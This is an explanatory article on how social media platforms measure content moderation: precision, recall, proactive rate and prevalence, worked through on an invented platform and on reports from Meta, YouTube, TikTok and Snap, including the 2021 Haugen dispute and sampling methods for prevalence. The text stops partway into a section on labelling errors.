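# Content moderation metrics: prevalence, proactive rate, and the trade-off between wrongful removals and missed violations

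## What moderation systems do and what their reports count

Content moderation is the enforcement of a social media platform's own rules about what its users may post. The rules cover nudity, threats, hate speech, terrorist propaganda, spam and similar matters, and *violating content* is content that breaks them. Violating content is not the same as illegal or harmful content, because a platform's rules can be narrower or wider than the law, and a post can hurt somebody without breaking the platform's rules.

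Since 2018, several of the largest platforms have published regular reports on how well they enforce these rules. The reports are based on a few figures: the number of items the platform removed, the share it found before a user complained, how often people still saw violating posts, and how often removals were mistakes. Each figure comes from a particular stage of a fairly long process and is hard to interpret without knowing that process.

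### One post's path through the system

YouTube's automated systems scan a video or comment as soon as a user tries to publish it, according to the company's enforcement FAQ. One check looks for copies of files that the platform has already found to violate its rules. The system computes a hash, a short code that serves as a digital fingerprint of the upload, and searches for it in a list of hashes of those files. If it finds a match, YouTube removes the upload automatically.

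Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, also matches near copies. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading image about public health and a screenshot of the same image with the computer's menu bar showing. The system should catch both, but not a third image that looks almost identical, because two changed words in its headline make it accurate. The system will take down the accurate image if its matching is too loose and miss the screenshot if its matching is too strict.

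Most posts match nothing, so the platform relies on a classifier, a machine-learning model trained on earlier human decisions. It gives each post a *classifier score* from 0 to 1, an estimate of how likely the post is to break a given rule. At Meta, the model only makes the prediction. A separate system then deletes the post, sends it to a human reviewer, *demotes* it (shows it to fewer people) or leaves it alone. Someone at the company has to choose the score at which each action happens, called a *threshold*.

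Platforms remove content without human review when their systems' confidence is highest. Facebook had long handled spam this way. Its *How We Review Content* (2020) describes extending the approach to all types of violation, with automatic removal where there was "an extremely high likelihood of violation".

Human reviewers handle doubtful cases. Meta has over 15,000 reviewers, who work in more than 80 languages, according to Meta's *Detecting violations*. They cannot read everything, so software ranks the queue. Meta says the ranking takes into account how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A post that very probably breaks a minor rule can therefore wait behind many others if hardly anyone is sharing it.

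Users can report posts, but they are often wrong about the rules, as Facebook vice presidents Alex Schultz and Guy Rosen noted in *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2018), the guide that accompanied the company's first enforcement report. Schultz and Rosen attributed this partly to honest disagreement among two billion people about what Facebook should allow. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, received 22.1 million in-app reports in the second half of 2025 and took 6.9 million enforcement actions in response (Snap, *Transparency Report*, 2026). Several people can report the same item, so the ratio doesn't measure how often users are right. YouTube removes a video on a user's report only after a person has reviewed it, while at Meta, software may settle the report by itself.

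Platforms can act on content without deleting it. Facebook covers some disturbing pictures with a warning, and YouTube can restrict a video to adults or turn off comments and sharing. Meta includes warning screens in *content actioned*, its count of the items it removed or otherwise acted on, while YouTube leaves age restrictions and disabled features out of its report.

Finally, the user who posted the photo appeals, and a reviewer either upholds the removal or reverses it and restores the photo. Meta also restores some posts without an appeal, when it notices its own mistake or when circumstances change, according to the *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, its regular public report on these figures.

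### Four outcomes and an invented platform

Whatever route the photo took, it either broke the rules or did not, and it was either removed or left up, which makes four possible outcomes. A post counts as breaking the rules here if a careful reviewer applying the written policy would decide that it did. No real platform publishes the number of posts in all four groups, so the table below uses an invented platform that hosts 1,000,000 posts in some period. Of these, 10,000 break its rules, and the platform removes 3,000.

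| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 2,700 (correct removals) | 7,300 (missed violations) | 10,000 |
| Not violating | 300 (wrongful removals) | 989,700 (correctly left alone) | 990,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 997,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 300 wrongful removals are *over-enforcement*; statisticians call them false positives. The 7,300 missed violations are *under-enforcement*, or false negatives. Two ratios summarise how the platform did:

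- *Precision* is correct removals divided by all removals: 2,700 ÷ 3,000, or 90%.
- *Recall* is correct removals divided by all violating posts: 2,700 ÷ 10,000, or 27%.

Precision and recall are of little use separately, because a platform could get close to perfect precision by removing only a dozen posts it was certain about, and perfect recall by deleting everything.

Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Precision depends only on the left-hand column, and the platform knows which posts are in it because it removed them. It can estimate precision by having people recheck a sample of those decisions. Recall depends on the whole top row, including the 7,300 posts that the platform never noticed, or noticed and misjudged. To estimate their number, someone has to check posts among the 997,000 still up.

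The invented platform removed 2,850 of the 3,000 posts before any user had reported them, and the other 150 after a report. These figures give its *proactive rate*, the share of actioned items that the platform found and acted on before any user reported them. Its users viewed posts 100 million times in all, and 50,000 of those views were of violating posts. These figures give its *prevalence*, the share of all views that were of violating content. Real platforms estimate prevalence by having reviewers label a sample.

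| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 2,850 of 3,000 removals | 95% |
| Precision | 2,700 of 3,000 removals | 90% |
| Recall | 2,700 of 10,000 violating posts | 27% |
| Prevalence | 50,000 of 100,000,000 views | 0.05% |
| Wrongful removals as a share of all posts | 300 of 1,000,000 posts | 0.03% |

All five figures are true of the same platform in the same period. A press officer would presumably lead with the 95% and the 0.03%, and a critic with the 27% or the 7,300 violating posts that the platform left up.

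Proactive rate and precision are both shares of what the platform removed, so they don't measure what it missed. If the platform had missed 73,000 violations instead of 7,300, the proactive rate would still be 95% and precision would still be 90%, but recall would have dropped below 4%.

The table also expresses the 300 mistakes as two rates, one in ten removals and three in ten thousand posts. The second rate is small mostly because the platform removes so few posts. If all 3,000 removals had been mistakes, wrongful removals would still be only 0.3% of posts. Real companies use both rates. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the company's errors at about one in ten removals and, in the same sentence, at fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content produced.

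Prevalence uses a different base again, the total number of views. Violating posts make up 1% of the posts on the invented platform but only 0.05% of the views, because they average five views each while the typical post gets about a hundred. The platform may have caught the popular ones early, or few people may have wanted to see them. Readers can't tell from prevalence which explanation is right, or whether the 50,000 views were spread over thousands of posts or went mostly to one that the platform missed.

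Writers can easily switch denominators without noticing. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* claimed that automated flagging could detect "94% of all violative content on YouTube". Taken literally, that is a claim of remarkably high recall. But YouTube's report doesn't count the violations YouTube never found. It does break down removed videos by whether a machine or a person flagged them first, and the 94% is almost certainly a share of those videos. The same wording applied to the invented platform would mean that it caught 95% of violations, when it caught 27%.

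### How the reports began and what they now contain

YouTube was the first to report such figures, in April 2018. Its *More information, faster removals, more people* (2018) covered the last three months of 2017, when the company removed over 8 million videos. Machines first flagged 6.7 million of them, and 76% of those machine-flagged videos were removed before anyone watched them.

Facebook followed on 15 May 2018 with a preliminary report on the six months from October 2017. The report could hardly have gone back further. Schultz and Rosen explained that until 2017 reviewers did not have to record which rule a removed post had broken, and that the company's internal measures had been about things like operational efficiency. Their guide set out four questions: how prevalent violations were, how much content the company acted on, how much of it the company found before users reported it,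 and how quickly it acted. They had no figure ready for the fourth. They acknowledged the weaknesses of the other three, and singled out prevalence as "the number to which we hold ourselves accountable".

Facebook said it published its enforcement reports to be accountable, and it was also under outside pressure. The think tank New America had helped draft the Santa Clara Principles, a set of recommendations on transparency in moderation, and used them to press platforms for data on removals, notice to affected users and a proper right of appeal. By November 2019, when New America's *Digging into Facebook's Fourth Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2019) appeared, Facebook had added counts of appealed and restored content and had begun to cover Instagram. New America welcomed this and listed what was still missing, including a single total for removals across all rules and figures for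 how much content users had flagged and how much of that was removed. Meta has since published the total for removals in its *Cross-Policy Data*, along with overall precision and the number of wrongful removals.

Facebook also had outsiders check its metrics. An independent group reviewed them in 2019, and in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), Facebook accepted some of the group's recommendations and rejected a few as unworkable. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, First Quarter 2022* (2022) states that the accounting firm EY later examined the figures and concluded that Meta had calculated them according to the stated criteria and presented them fairly "in all material respects". EY's conclusion is reassuring about the calculations, but it doesn't address whether the criteria measure the right things.

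TikTok's first transparency report, published in December 2019, covered only legal requests. The company first published removal figures in July 2020. *Our H2 2019 Transparency Report* (Beckerman and Han, 2020) states that TikTok removed 49.2 million videos in the second half of 2019, 98.2% of them before any user reported them and 89.4% before anyone viewed them. When YouTube released its data for the end of 2020, it added a version of prevalence called the *violative view rate*, which it had tracked internally since 2017.

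The four companies' reports now overlap but do not quite match. Meta reports five standing measures for each policy area, which its *Sharing results* describes: prevalence, content actioned, proactive rate, content appealed, and content restored. In December 2025 it added precision, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts at around 91% on Facebook. Meta published the report quarterly until 2026, when it moved to a half-yearly schedule to fit the timetable of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to publish transparency reports.

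YouTube counts removed videos, removed comments and terminated channels. It also reports who or what flagged the content, how many creators appealed and how many videos it reinstated. Its violative view rate leaves out spam. Since late 2023 YouTube has also grouped removed videos by how many views they had before removal, in bands from zero to more than 10,000, which gives some idea of how late the removals came.

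TikTok's headline numbers measure volume and speed. Between April and June 2026, it removed 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos published, 99.5% of them before any report and 92.7% within a day of posting, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It reinstated 6.3 million after appeals. Snap reports a violative view rate of about 0.01%, the median time from detection to action, and separate totals for enforcement that began with user reports and with automated detection. From those totals, roughly 34% of enforcement began with automated detection. This share and TikTok's 99.5% can't be used to rank the companies, because Snap counts actions against accounts as well as content, while TikTok counts videos.

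Meta, YouTube and Snap do not list recall among their measures. The closest measure any of them publishes is the share of views that go to violating content, which includes violations the company missed if someone viewed them.

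## Removal counts and the proactive rate

### What Meta counts as an action

The content actioned figure in these reports depends on some fairly arbitrary counting rules. According to Meta's *Content actioned*, removing a Facebook post with four photos adds five to the total, one for each photo and one for the post itself. If Meta removes only two of the four photos, it counts two. On Instagram, it removes the whole post and counts one, however many photos the post contained. The same album can therefore count five times as much on Facebook as on Instagram.

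A post that breaks several rules counts once, usually under the most severe of them. But the charts in TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2021), which covers the second half of 2020, list a video under every policy it broke.

Meta also doesn't count the spam and fake accounts that its systems block at creation, which it thinks would add millions a day. When it disables an account, it counts only the posts that it judged to be violating and acted on individually. If it acted on three posts, the total goes up by three, even if two thousand others disappear with the account. These exclusions are defensible, but they mean that a company that got better at stopping spammers before they could post would report fewer removals.

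The total also counts a warning screen the same as a deletion. The outside group that reviewed the metrics in 2019 suggested separating the two, as Facebook acknowledged at the time. Mistaken removals stay in the total too, at least at TikTok, which explained in a note to its charts for 2023 that restored videos appear in both the removal and the restoration totals. If TikTok still counts this way, the 6.3 million videos it reinstated between April and June 2026 did not reduce its removal figures.

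### Why a count rises

Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2022 are unusually useful here because the company gave a reason for each large change. Rosen, in *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022*, reported these movements on Facebook from one quarter to the next:

| Type of content | Second quarter | Third quarter | Rosen's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 734 million | 1.4 billion | More spam attacks in August |
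| Drugs | 3.9 million | 4.1 million | Better detection |
| Terrorism | 13.5 million | 16.7 million | Harmless videos in a matching bank |
| Hate speech | 13.5 million | 10.6 million | Fewer mistakes by the software |
| Incitement to violence | 19.3 million | 14.4 million | Fewer mistakes by the software |

Three of the counts rose for unrelated reasons. The spam count nearly doubled because spammers were more active. The drugs count rose because Meta's software found more, the reason most readers would probably assume for any increase.

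The terrorism figure rose because Meta had mistakenly put harmless videos into its matching bank, the store of known violating files against which it checks uploads. Its systems then removed copies of those videos as terrorist content. Meta eventually restored them, but the removals had already raised the quarter's count by 3.2 million, or 24%. The same thing happened on a smaller scale on Instagram, where the count rose from 1.9 million to 2.2 million. One wrong entry in the bank can have a large effect because it leads to the removal of every copy that users have posted.

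Without Rosen's explanation, an outsider could not have told the terrorism increase from the drugs increase. Readers of these reports usually have no such explanation. TikTok's American business, which came under new management in January 2026 and now publishes separate reports, removed 14.6 million fake accounts between April and June, far more than in the previous quarter. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*, suggested that either spammers were targeting TikTok more or its detection was improving. Both are plausible, but given the matching bank error, it is also possible that some of the accounts were genuine.

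Counts also change when a company changes its policies or how it classifies and counts removals. TikTok widened its hate speech policy during 2020, and the share of its removals under that policy rose from 0.8% to 2%. In the same period, the share for suicide, self-harm and dangerous acts fell from 13.4% to 6.2%, partly because TikTok had started to classify risky behaviour by minors under its minor safety policy. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, a reported rise in fake account removals in the second quarter of 2023 came entirely from a change in how Meta counted them. Meta made the change because European law had lengthened the period in which users could appeal.

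### What the proactive rate divides by what

The proactive rate was supposed to say something about the quality of detection, which a bare count can't. If P is the number of items actioned before any user reported them and U is the number actioned after a report, the formula in Meta's *Proactive rate* is

proactive rate = P ÷ (P + U)

A violation that the platform missed is in neither P nor U, so the rate does not measure recall. Meta acknowledges that the rate leaves out the violations the company failed to detect, the views those violations received and the time detection took.

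The rate can rise in two ways. The platform can find more violations itself, which increases P, or it can act on fewer user reports, which reduces U. Suppose the invented platform from the previous section, with 2,850 removals before a report and 150 after one, moves its report button behind two extra menus. Fewer people report posts, and removals prompted by users fall from 150 to 50. Assume that the 100 posts nobody reports any more did break the rules. They now stay up, and the proactive rate rises from 95% to 98.3%.

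The table compares this change with four others that could happen on the same platform.

| What happens | Actioned before a report | Actioned after a report | Proactive rate | Wrongful removals | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,850 | 150 | 95.0% | 300 | 7,300 |
| Reporting becomes harder | 2,850 | 50 | 98.3% | 300 | 7,400 |
| Software finds 100 of the reported posts first | 2,950 | 50 | 98.3% | 300 | 7,300 |
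| Spammers post 7,000 identical links and software removes them all | 9,850 | 150 | 98.5% | 300 | 7,300 |
| A faulty matching bank removes 1,000 harmless posts | 3,850 | 150 | 96.3% | 1,300 | 7,300 |
| Software makes 200 fewer wrongful removals | 2,650 | 150 | 94.6% | 100 | 7,300 |

The second and third rows have the same rate to one decimal place. In the third, the platform reaches 100 bad posts sooner, while in the second it never reaches those posts. A reader who saw only the rise from 95% to 98.3% could not tell which had happened.

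The spam row follows Meta's own example, in which spammers share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. If Meta spots the link before anyone reports it, the proactive rate rises during the attack and drops afterwards, even though the detection technology does not change. The rate falls in the last row, which is the only row that shows a clear improvement for users who follow the rules.

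The proactive rate also depends on the mix of violations. Among the videos that TikTok's moderators removed in the second half of 2020, they caught 97.1% of those that endangered minors before any user reported them, but only 72.9% of the hateful ones and 66.5% of those involving harassment and bullying. TikTok said linguistic and cultural nuance made harassment harder to catch. A platform's overall rate will therefore rise when easily recognised material makes up more of its removals, even if it gets no better at any single category. TikTok said these figures were understated because they left out videos that its software had removed automatically. Those removals would normally be proactive, so including them would have raised every rate.

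### When a falling rate is good news

Something like the last row of the table apparently happened at Meta in 2022. Between the second and third quarters, Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech fell from 95.6% to 90.2%. Rosen attributed the drop to better accuracy. Meta had used data from past appeals to find posts that its software might have removed by mistake because it lacked cultural context. The software had become better at recognising, for example, insults that friends use as jokes. The rate for incitement to violence fell from 98.2% to 94.3% for much the same reason.

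The explanation seems to account for only part of the fall. Wrongful removals by software count as proactive, so making fewer of them lowers the rate, but removals that followed a user report also increased. By Rosen's own figures, Facebook acted on 13.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter, and 4.4% of those, or about 0.6 million, followed a user report. In the third quarter it was 9.8% of 10.6 million, or a little over 1 million. If Meta had only stopped making mistakes, and removals after a report had stayed at 0.6 million, the rate would have dropped only to about 94.4%. Most of the fall therefore came from the increase in removals after a report. For incitement, these more than doubled, from about 0.35 million to about 0.8 million.

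One likely reason is that the more cautious software also stopped removing some real violations, which then stayed up until a user reported them. Users may also have reported more content, or reviewers may have agreed with their reports more often. Rosen added that the prevalence of harmful content stayed fairly steady over the two quarters, so if Facebook was leaving more hate speech up for longer, the effect on what people saw was too small to stand out.

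The proactive rate for bullying and harassment fell from 76.7% to 67.8% on Facebook and from 87.4% to 84.3% on Instagram. Rosen attributed the decline to improved accuracy and a bug that has since been fixed, but did not say how much each contributed.

### Changes in how Meta counts a report

Whether an action is proactive depends on what counts as a user report, and Meta has revised its definition twice. Suppose its software flags a post on Monday, a user reports the post on Tuesday, and Meta removes it on Wednesday. Until late 2022, Meta counted the removal as proactive because the software flagged the post before the user reported it. In February 2023, Meta announced that it was counting such cases as reactive, starting with the fourth quarter of 2022. An action now counts as proactive only if Meta finds the content and acts on it before anyone reports it.

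The stricter definition is closer to what readers would take the term to mean, and other things being equal, it lowers the rate. In *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Fourth Quarter 2022*, Rosen mentioned shifts in several areas and stressed that Meta had changed only the measurement, not how it looked for violations. In its list of corrections, Meta described the differences as minor and published the rates under both methods for two quarters, so readers can at least check.

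The second revision, announced in November 2023, by contrast raised proactive rates for several types of violation, although Meta's software had not found anything sooner than before. Previously, when a user reported a post, Meta treated all the comments under it as reported too, so if it deleted ten of those comments, it recorded ten actions prompted by users. From the third quarter of 2023, it treated a comment as reported only if someone had reported that particular comment.

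A similar oddity remains with Pages, the public profiles that businesses and organisations run on Facebook. Meta doesn't count a report of a whole Page as a report of the posts on it. If a user reports a Page and a reviewer then removes some of its posts, Meta records those removals as proactive unless someone had also reported the posts individually.

Logging errors have also distorted the proactive rate. In November 2019 Meta disclosed that one of its systems, which dealt mainly with posts containing links, had not recorded certain removals if nobody tried to view the post within seven days. The company couldn't work out the number of unrecorded removals, so it described both its spam count and its proactive rate for spam in that period as minimum estimates.

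### The dispute of 2021

The difference between the proactive rate and recall became a public controversy in the autumn of 2021. Frances Haugen, a whistleblower who had worked at Facebook, filed eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One, as summarised in Just Security's *SEC Complaints*, accused the company of misleading investors by advertising that it proactively removed over 90% of identified hate speech when it removed as little as 3% to 5% of all hate speech.

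The lower figure came from an internal study from that year. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes the study's statement that Facebook "may action as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement.

Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* carries the opening of a report by *Wall Street Journal* journalists, who had also seen the documents. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for just 2% of the views of hate speech that broke Facebook's rules. He thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3% to 5%. Meanwhile, Facebook publicly reported a proactive rate above 97% for hate speech.

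Both figures can be right. Suppose users post 100,000 hateful items, each with the same number of views. Software removes 4,000 of them before anyone complains, and Facebook removes another 120 after user reports. The proactive rate is 4,000 out of 4,120, or 97%. The share of all hateful items that software removed is 4,000 out of 100,000, or 4%. The proactive rate is so much higher because it excludes the 95,880 items that Facebook did not remove.

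The internal estimates didn't exactly measure recall either. As the *Journal* described them, they weighted posts by views and counted only automated removals, which left out demotions and posts that human reviewers deleted after a complaint. The weighting could also have made the software look worse than it was. A post deleted within seconds gets hardly any views, so if the employees counted only the views a post had actually received, the fastest removals would barely have affected the estimates. Just Security, while sympathetic to Haugen, noted that the company's executives and researchers had framed their numbers so differently that they were hard to compare. Still, only an enormous distortion could explain the gap between 3% to 5% and the impression that a 97% rate leaves on a casual reader.

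Facebook's leaders may have added to that impression. According to the complaint, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook removed about 94% of hate speech. If he put it that way, he was treating a figure that was almost certainly a proactive rate as if it were recall, much as YouTube did with its own 94%.

The documents contained a more serious charge, that Facebook had made the rate look better by discouraging complaints. The *Journal* reported that in 2019 the company cut the time human reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. Enforcement then depended more on software, which made the software look more successful in the public statistics. Hiding the report button on the invented platform worked the same way. Saving money on reviewers would have been reason enough for the cut, so Facebook may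 not have intended the effect on the statistics.

But the cut can't explain most of the long-term rise. When Facebook first published the figure for hate speech, its systems had found only 23.6% of what it removed, or about 31 proactive removals for every 100 that followed a report. When the rate reached 97%, there were more than 3,000 for every 100. If proactive removals had stayed the same, removals after a report would have had to fall by about 99% to produce that change. Facebook's software must have been removing much more than before, though the proactive rate doesn't show what share of all hate speech that was.

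### Rosen's reply

Rosen responded for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, rejecting the claims that its technology was inadequate and that it had deliberately misrepresented its progress. He argued that looking only at removals was the wrong way to judge the work because removal was one tool among several. Facebook needed to be confident that a post was hate speech before deleting it. When it was less sure, it could show the post to fewer people, send it for further review, or stop recommending Groups and Pages that regularly posted such material.

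Rosen defended the high threshold for automatic removal, arguing that a lower one would hurt the people the policy was meant to protect. People who describe racist abuse they have received, or who condemn such abuse, often have to repeat the words, and software can easily mistake their posts for abuse.

Rosen accepted much of the criticism of the proactive rate. He said it showed how far the company had come since 2016, when it relied mainly on user reports, but acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and ignored the effect of demotion. He wrote that Facebook therefore regarded prevalence as its most important measure and also used it internally. The prevalence of hate speech was about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, and had fallen by almost half over three quarters. He attributed a significant part of the decline to improved and expanded AI systems. He also cited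 the 2019 outside review and the audit Facebook had promised.

Much of this is convincing. If Facebook demotes a hateful post so that hardly anyone sees it, a measure of removals will count the post as a failure, even though the demotion may have spared its victims most of the harm. Unlike the proactive rate, prevalence can capture that benefit. A prevalence of 0.05% is also consistent with a removal share of 3% to 5%, because hate speech can be a tiny part of what people see even if software removes very little of it.

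But Rosen didn't dispute the internal estimates, offer better ones, or address the reduced review of complaints. He also didn't discuss a drawback of demotion. According to the *Journal*, Facebook didn't punish accounts when it only demoted their posts, so their owners could keep posting. And if prevalence was the measure that mattered, it is unclear why company executives had so often quoted the proactive rate instead.

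### TikTok's leakage rates

TikTok employees had noticed the same problem. The evidence became public by accident in October 2024, when fourteen American attorneys general sued the company over its effects on young people. Kentucky had redacted parts of its complaint improperly, and journalists at Kentucky Public Radio could read the hidden passages by copying and pasting the text. A judge soon sealed the whole complaint, but reporters from NPR and the Associated Press had already seen it.

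As Allyn, Goodman and Kerr recounted in *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), the complaint listed internal "leakage" rates, meaning the share of violating content that TikTok did not remove:

| Category | Leakage rate |
|---|---|
| Leading minors off the platform | 30.36% |
| Minor sexual solicitation | 33.33% |
| Normalisation of paedophilia | 35.71% |
| Minor physical abuse | 39.13% |
| Glorification of minor sexual assault | 50% |
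| Fetishising minors | 100% |

Leakage is one minus recall. A rate of 30.36% means that TikTok dealt with about 70% of the violations in that category, and a rate of 100% means that it dealt with none. TikTok's public report for the second half of 2020 gave a proactive rate of 97.1% for its policy on the safety of minors. The figures may come from different years, and the leakage categories are much narrower than the policy. But they would be compatible even for the same videos in the same month, because the proactive rate describes what TikTok removed and leakage describes what it left up.

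The leakage rates look as if they came from small samples, since 5 missed videos out of 14 would give 35.71% and 9 out of 23 would give 39.13%. If so, the true rates could be considerably higher or lower, and the 100% might be based on only a handful of videos. The figures also became public through a complaint, and the plaintiff had a strong incentive to choose the worst ones. TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, accused the state of picking misleading quotations and taking outdated documents out of context, but his statement did not include any other leakage rates.

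The Associated Press independently reported two of the rates, roughly 36% and 50%, in an article ABC News published as *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The article also quoted an internal TikTok communication that described the company's moderation metrics as "largely misleading". It said the company was good at moderating what it caught, but "these metrics do not account for the content that we miss". This last point is true of any proactive rate, so small samples don't weaken it.

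TikTok still features its proactive rate prominently. The rate for all videos was 92.4% in the second half of 2020. IT-Online, a South African news site, reported a rate of 99.1% for the last quarter of 2025. The rate for April to June 2026 was 99.5%, which TikTok's press service called an all-time record in a statement reproduced in 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*. Meta's rates, however, have fallen since 2025.

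At this level, the proactive rate mostly measures how rarely TikTok removes a video after a user has reported it. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos, of which 0.9%, or about 1.6 million, had already been reported. In the second quarter of 2026, it removed 188.3 million, of which 0.5%, or about 0.9 million, had already been reported. The record rate is therefore due more to the drop of some 600,000 in removals after a report than to the increase of 13 million in total removals. The explanation most favorable to TikTok is that its software now catches those videos before users report them. There is some support for this, since automated removals rose from 152.6 million in the earlier quarter to 183.3 million in the later one, according to the count allAfrica published for the later quarter. But removals after a report would also have fallen if fewer people had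 reported videos or if TikTok had rejected more of their reports.

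## How prevalence is estimated

Prevalence avoids the main weakness of the proactive rate because it is based on what users saw, whether or not the platform acted on it. Facebook gives four reasons why people see violating content: the company finds it too late, takes time to review it, wrongly decides to leave it up, or never learns of it. Prevalence includes views in all four cases. No large platform can check every view, so Facebook labels a sample and estimates prevalence from it. The estimate depends on the size of the sample and on how accurately the labellers apply the rules.

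### Why companies sample views

Meta records a view when content appears on a user's screen. A post with several photos gets one view when a user scrolls to it, and a photo gets a separate view if the user clicks to enlarge it. Reviewers label the entire post even if the sampled view showed only part of it. If a post has ten photos and only the last one breaks the rules, a user who saw just the first still adds a violating view. When Meta covers a disturbing picture with a warning, the calculation includes the views it received beforehand. The samples come from parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of all views, and exclude private conversations.

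A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Facebook considers this an advantage and compares prevalence to air quality, where regulators measure the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. The method assumes that harm is proportional to views, which is more plausible for some kinds of content than for others.

The Data Transparency Advisory Group, a group of outside experts that reviewed Facebook's metrics in 2019, wanted the company to also report the share of posts that broke its rules. They also asked for the share of all violating content that Facebook acted on, which would have been close to recall. Writing for Facebook, Plumb (2019) explained in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* why a sample of views can't easily supply either figure.

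On the invented platform from the first section, with its 100 million views and 10,000 violating posts, each view in a random sample of 200,000 stands for 500 views. To estimate the number of violating posts instead, an analyst has to divide 500 by the number of views each sampled violating post received. A post with 1,000 views then counts as half a post, and a post with a single view counts as 500, so drawing one such post by chance would add 500 to the estimated total. Posts that nobody viewed can't enter the sample, and Plumb added that the sample could miss posts that Facebook removed proactively. Facebook concluded that it would need a separate sampling and labelling operation and did not make this a priority.

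### How many views a sample needs

If reviewers label n randomly chosen views and find that x of them violate a policy, the estimated prevalence p is x ÷ n. The usual 95% range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

To plan a sample, a statistician chooses the margin of error d in advance and solves for n:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

A true prevalence of 0.05% would match both the invented platform's figure and the one Rosen cited for hate speech on Facebook in 2021. Estimating it with a margin of 0.01 percentage points would require a sample of 3.84 × 0.0005 × 0.9995 ÷ 0.0001², or about 192,000 views. The sample has to be this large because nearly all the views in it are harmless. Reviewers would expect to find only 96 violating views, and chance alone could easily make that 77 or 115.

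Halving the margin takes four times as many views, about 768,000. Kantor's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* gives Facebook's first published estimate of hate speech prevalence, which was 0.10% to 0.11% for July to September 2020. If that range was exactly 0.01 percentage points wide, a simple random sample would have needed about 1.6 million views. Rounding may have made the range look narrower than it was, and there are more efficient ways to sample.

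Meta says a 95% confidence interval means that if it repeated the measurement 100 times with different samples, about 95 of the intervals should contain the true value. The intervals account for random variation between samples but not for labelling mistakes.

Changes between quarters are less certain than either quarter's estimate. If both estimates have a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points, the difference between them has a margin of about 0.014. A rise from 0.05% to 0.06% could therefore be due to chance.

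### Sampling more where violations are common

A company can label far fewer views if it knows roughly where violations occur. For some policies, Meta uses *stratified sampling*, which means dividing views into categories and sampling some more heavily than others. In Meta's example, people see a violation more often in Groups than in Feed, so views in Groups are sampled more heavily.

Suppose Groups accounts for 10% of the invented platform's views and Feed for the other 90%. In Groups, 0.41% of views are of violating content, and in Feed 0.01%, so the overall prevalence is still 0.05%. The most efficient sample allocates views in proportion to each surface's share of all views multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prevalence on that surface. It reaches the same margin of 0.01 points with only about 91,000 views:

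| Surface | All views | Views sampled | Violating views expected in the sample | Views that each sampled view stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 million | 37,800 | 155 | 265 |
| Feed | 90 million | 53,200 | 5.3 | 1,690 |

Because Groups supplies about 42% of the sample but only 10% of the views, dividing the violations by the sample size would overstate prevalence, giving 160 out of 91,000, or about 0.18%, more than three times the true figure. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by multiplying each sampled view by one divided by its chance of selection, which is the number of views it represents. The 155 violating views from Groups then represent about 41,000 views and the 5.3 from Feed about 9,000, for a total of 50,000 out of 100 million, or 0.05%.

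The required sample is smaller only because the analyst samples Groups more heavily. If the analyst divided the sample between the surfaces in proportion to their views, its total size would still need to be about 191,000.

Stratified sampling works less well if violations move between strata. If more of them appeared in Feed, the weighted estimate would still be right on average, but it would rest on a few sampled violations that each counted for 1,690 views. Stratification can also make it harder to publish separate figures for particular groups of users. The advisory group had asked for these, and Plumb said Facebook's sampling might not allow them.

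### Why rare violations get only an upper limit

To estimate prevalence with a margin of error of one fifth of the estimate, reviewers need to find about 96 violating views, however rare the violation is. They have to review about 192,000 views to find that many at a prevalence of 0.05%, and 9.6 million at 0.001%. Meta publishes only an upper limit for its rarest violations. According to its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*, terrorist propaganda made up "at most 0.05%" of views on Facebook and at most 0.06% on Instagram in the last quarter of 2021.

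The simplest case is a sample with no violations. If the true prevalence is p, the chance of drawing n harmless views in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when p is 3 ÷ n. An analyst who finds no violations in 6,000 views can therefore be 95% confident that the prevalence is below 0.05%. The true figure could still be 0.04% or a thousandth of that.

The limit also depends on how many views the company samples. If the analyst labels another 6,000 views and again finds no violations, the limit falls to 0.025%, even though what users see hasn't changed. Meta warns that its limits may move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change in prevalence.

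### What labelling errors do

So far the labels have been perfect. Suppose instead that reviewers catch a share r of the violating views in the sample and wrongly flag a share f of the harmless ones. The prevalence they measure is

measured prevalence = r × p + f × (1 − p)

If the true prevalence is 0.05%, a sample of 100,000 views contains 50 violating views and 99,950 harmless ones. Reviewers who catch 90% of the violations find 45 of them. If they also wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless views, that adds about 100 false positives. They then report about 145 violating views, or 0.145%, which is nearly three times the true prevalence.

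| Situation | True prevalence | Violations caught | Harmless views wrongly flagged | Measured prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
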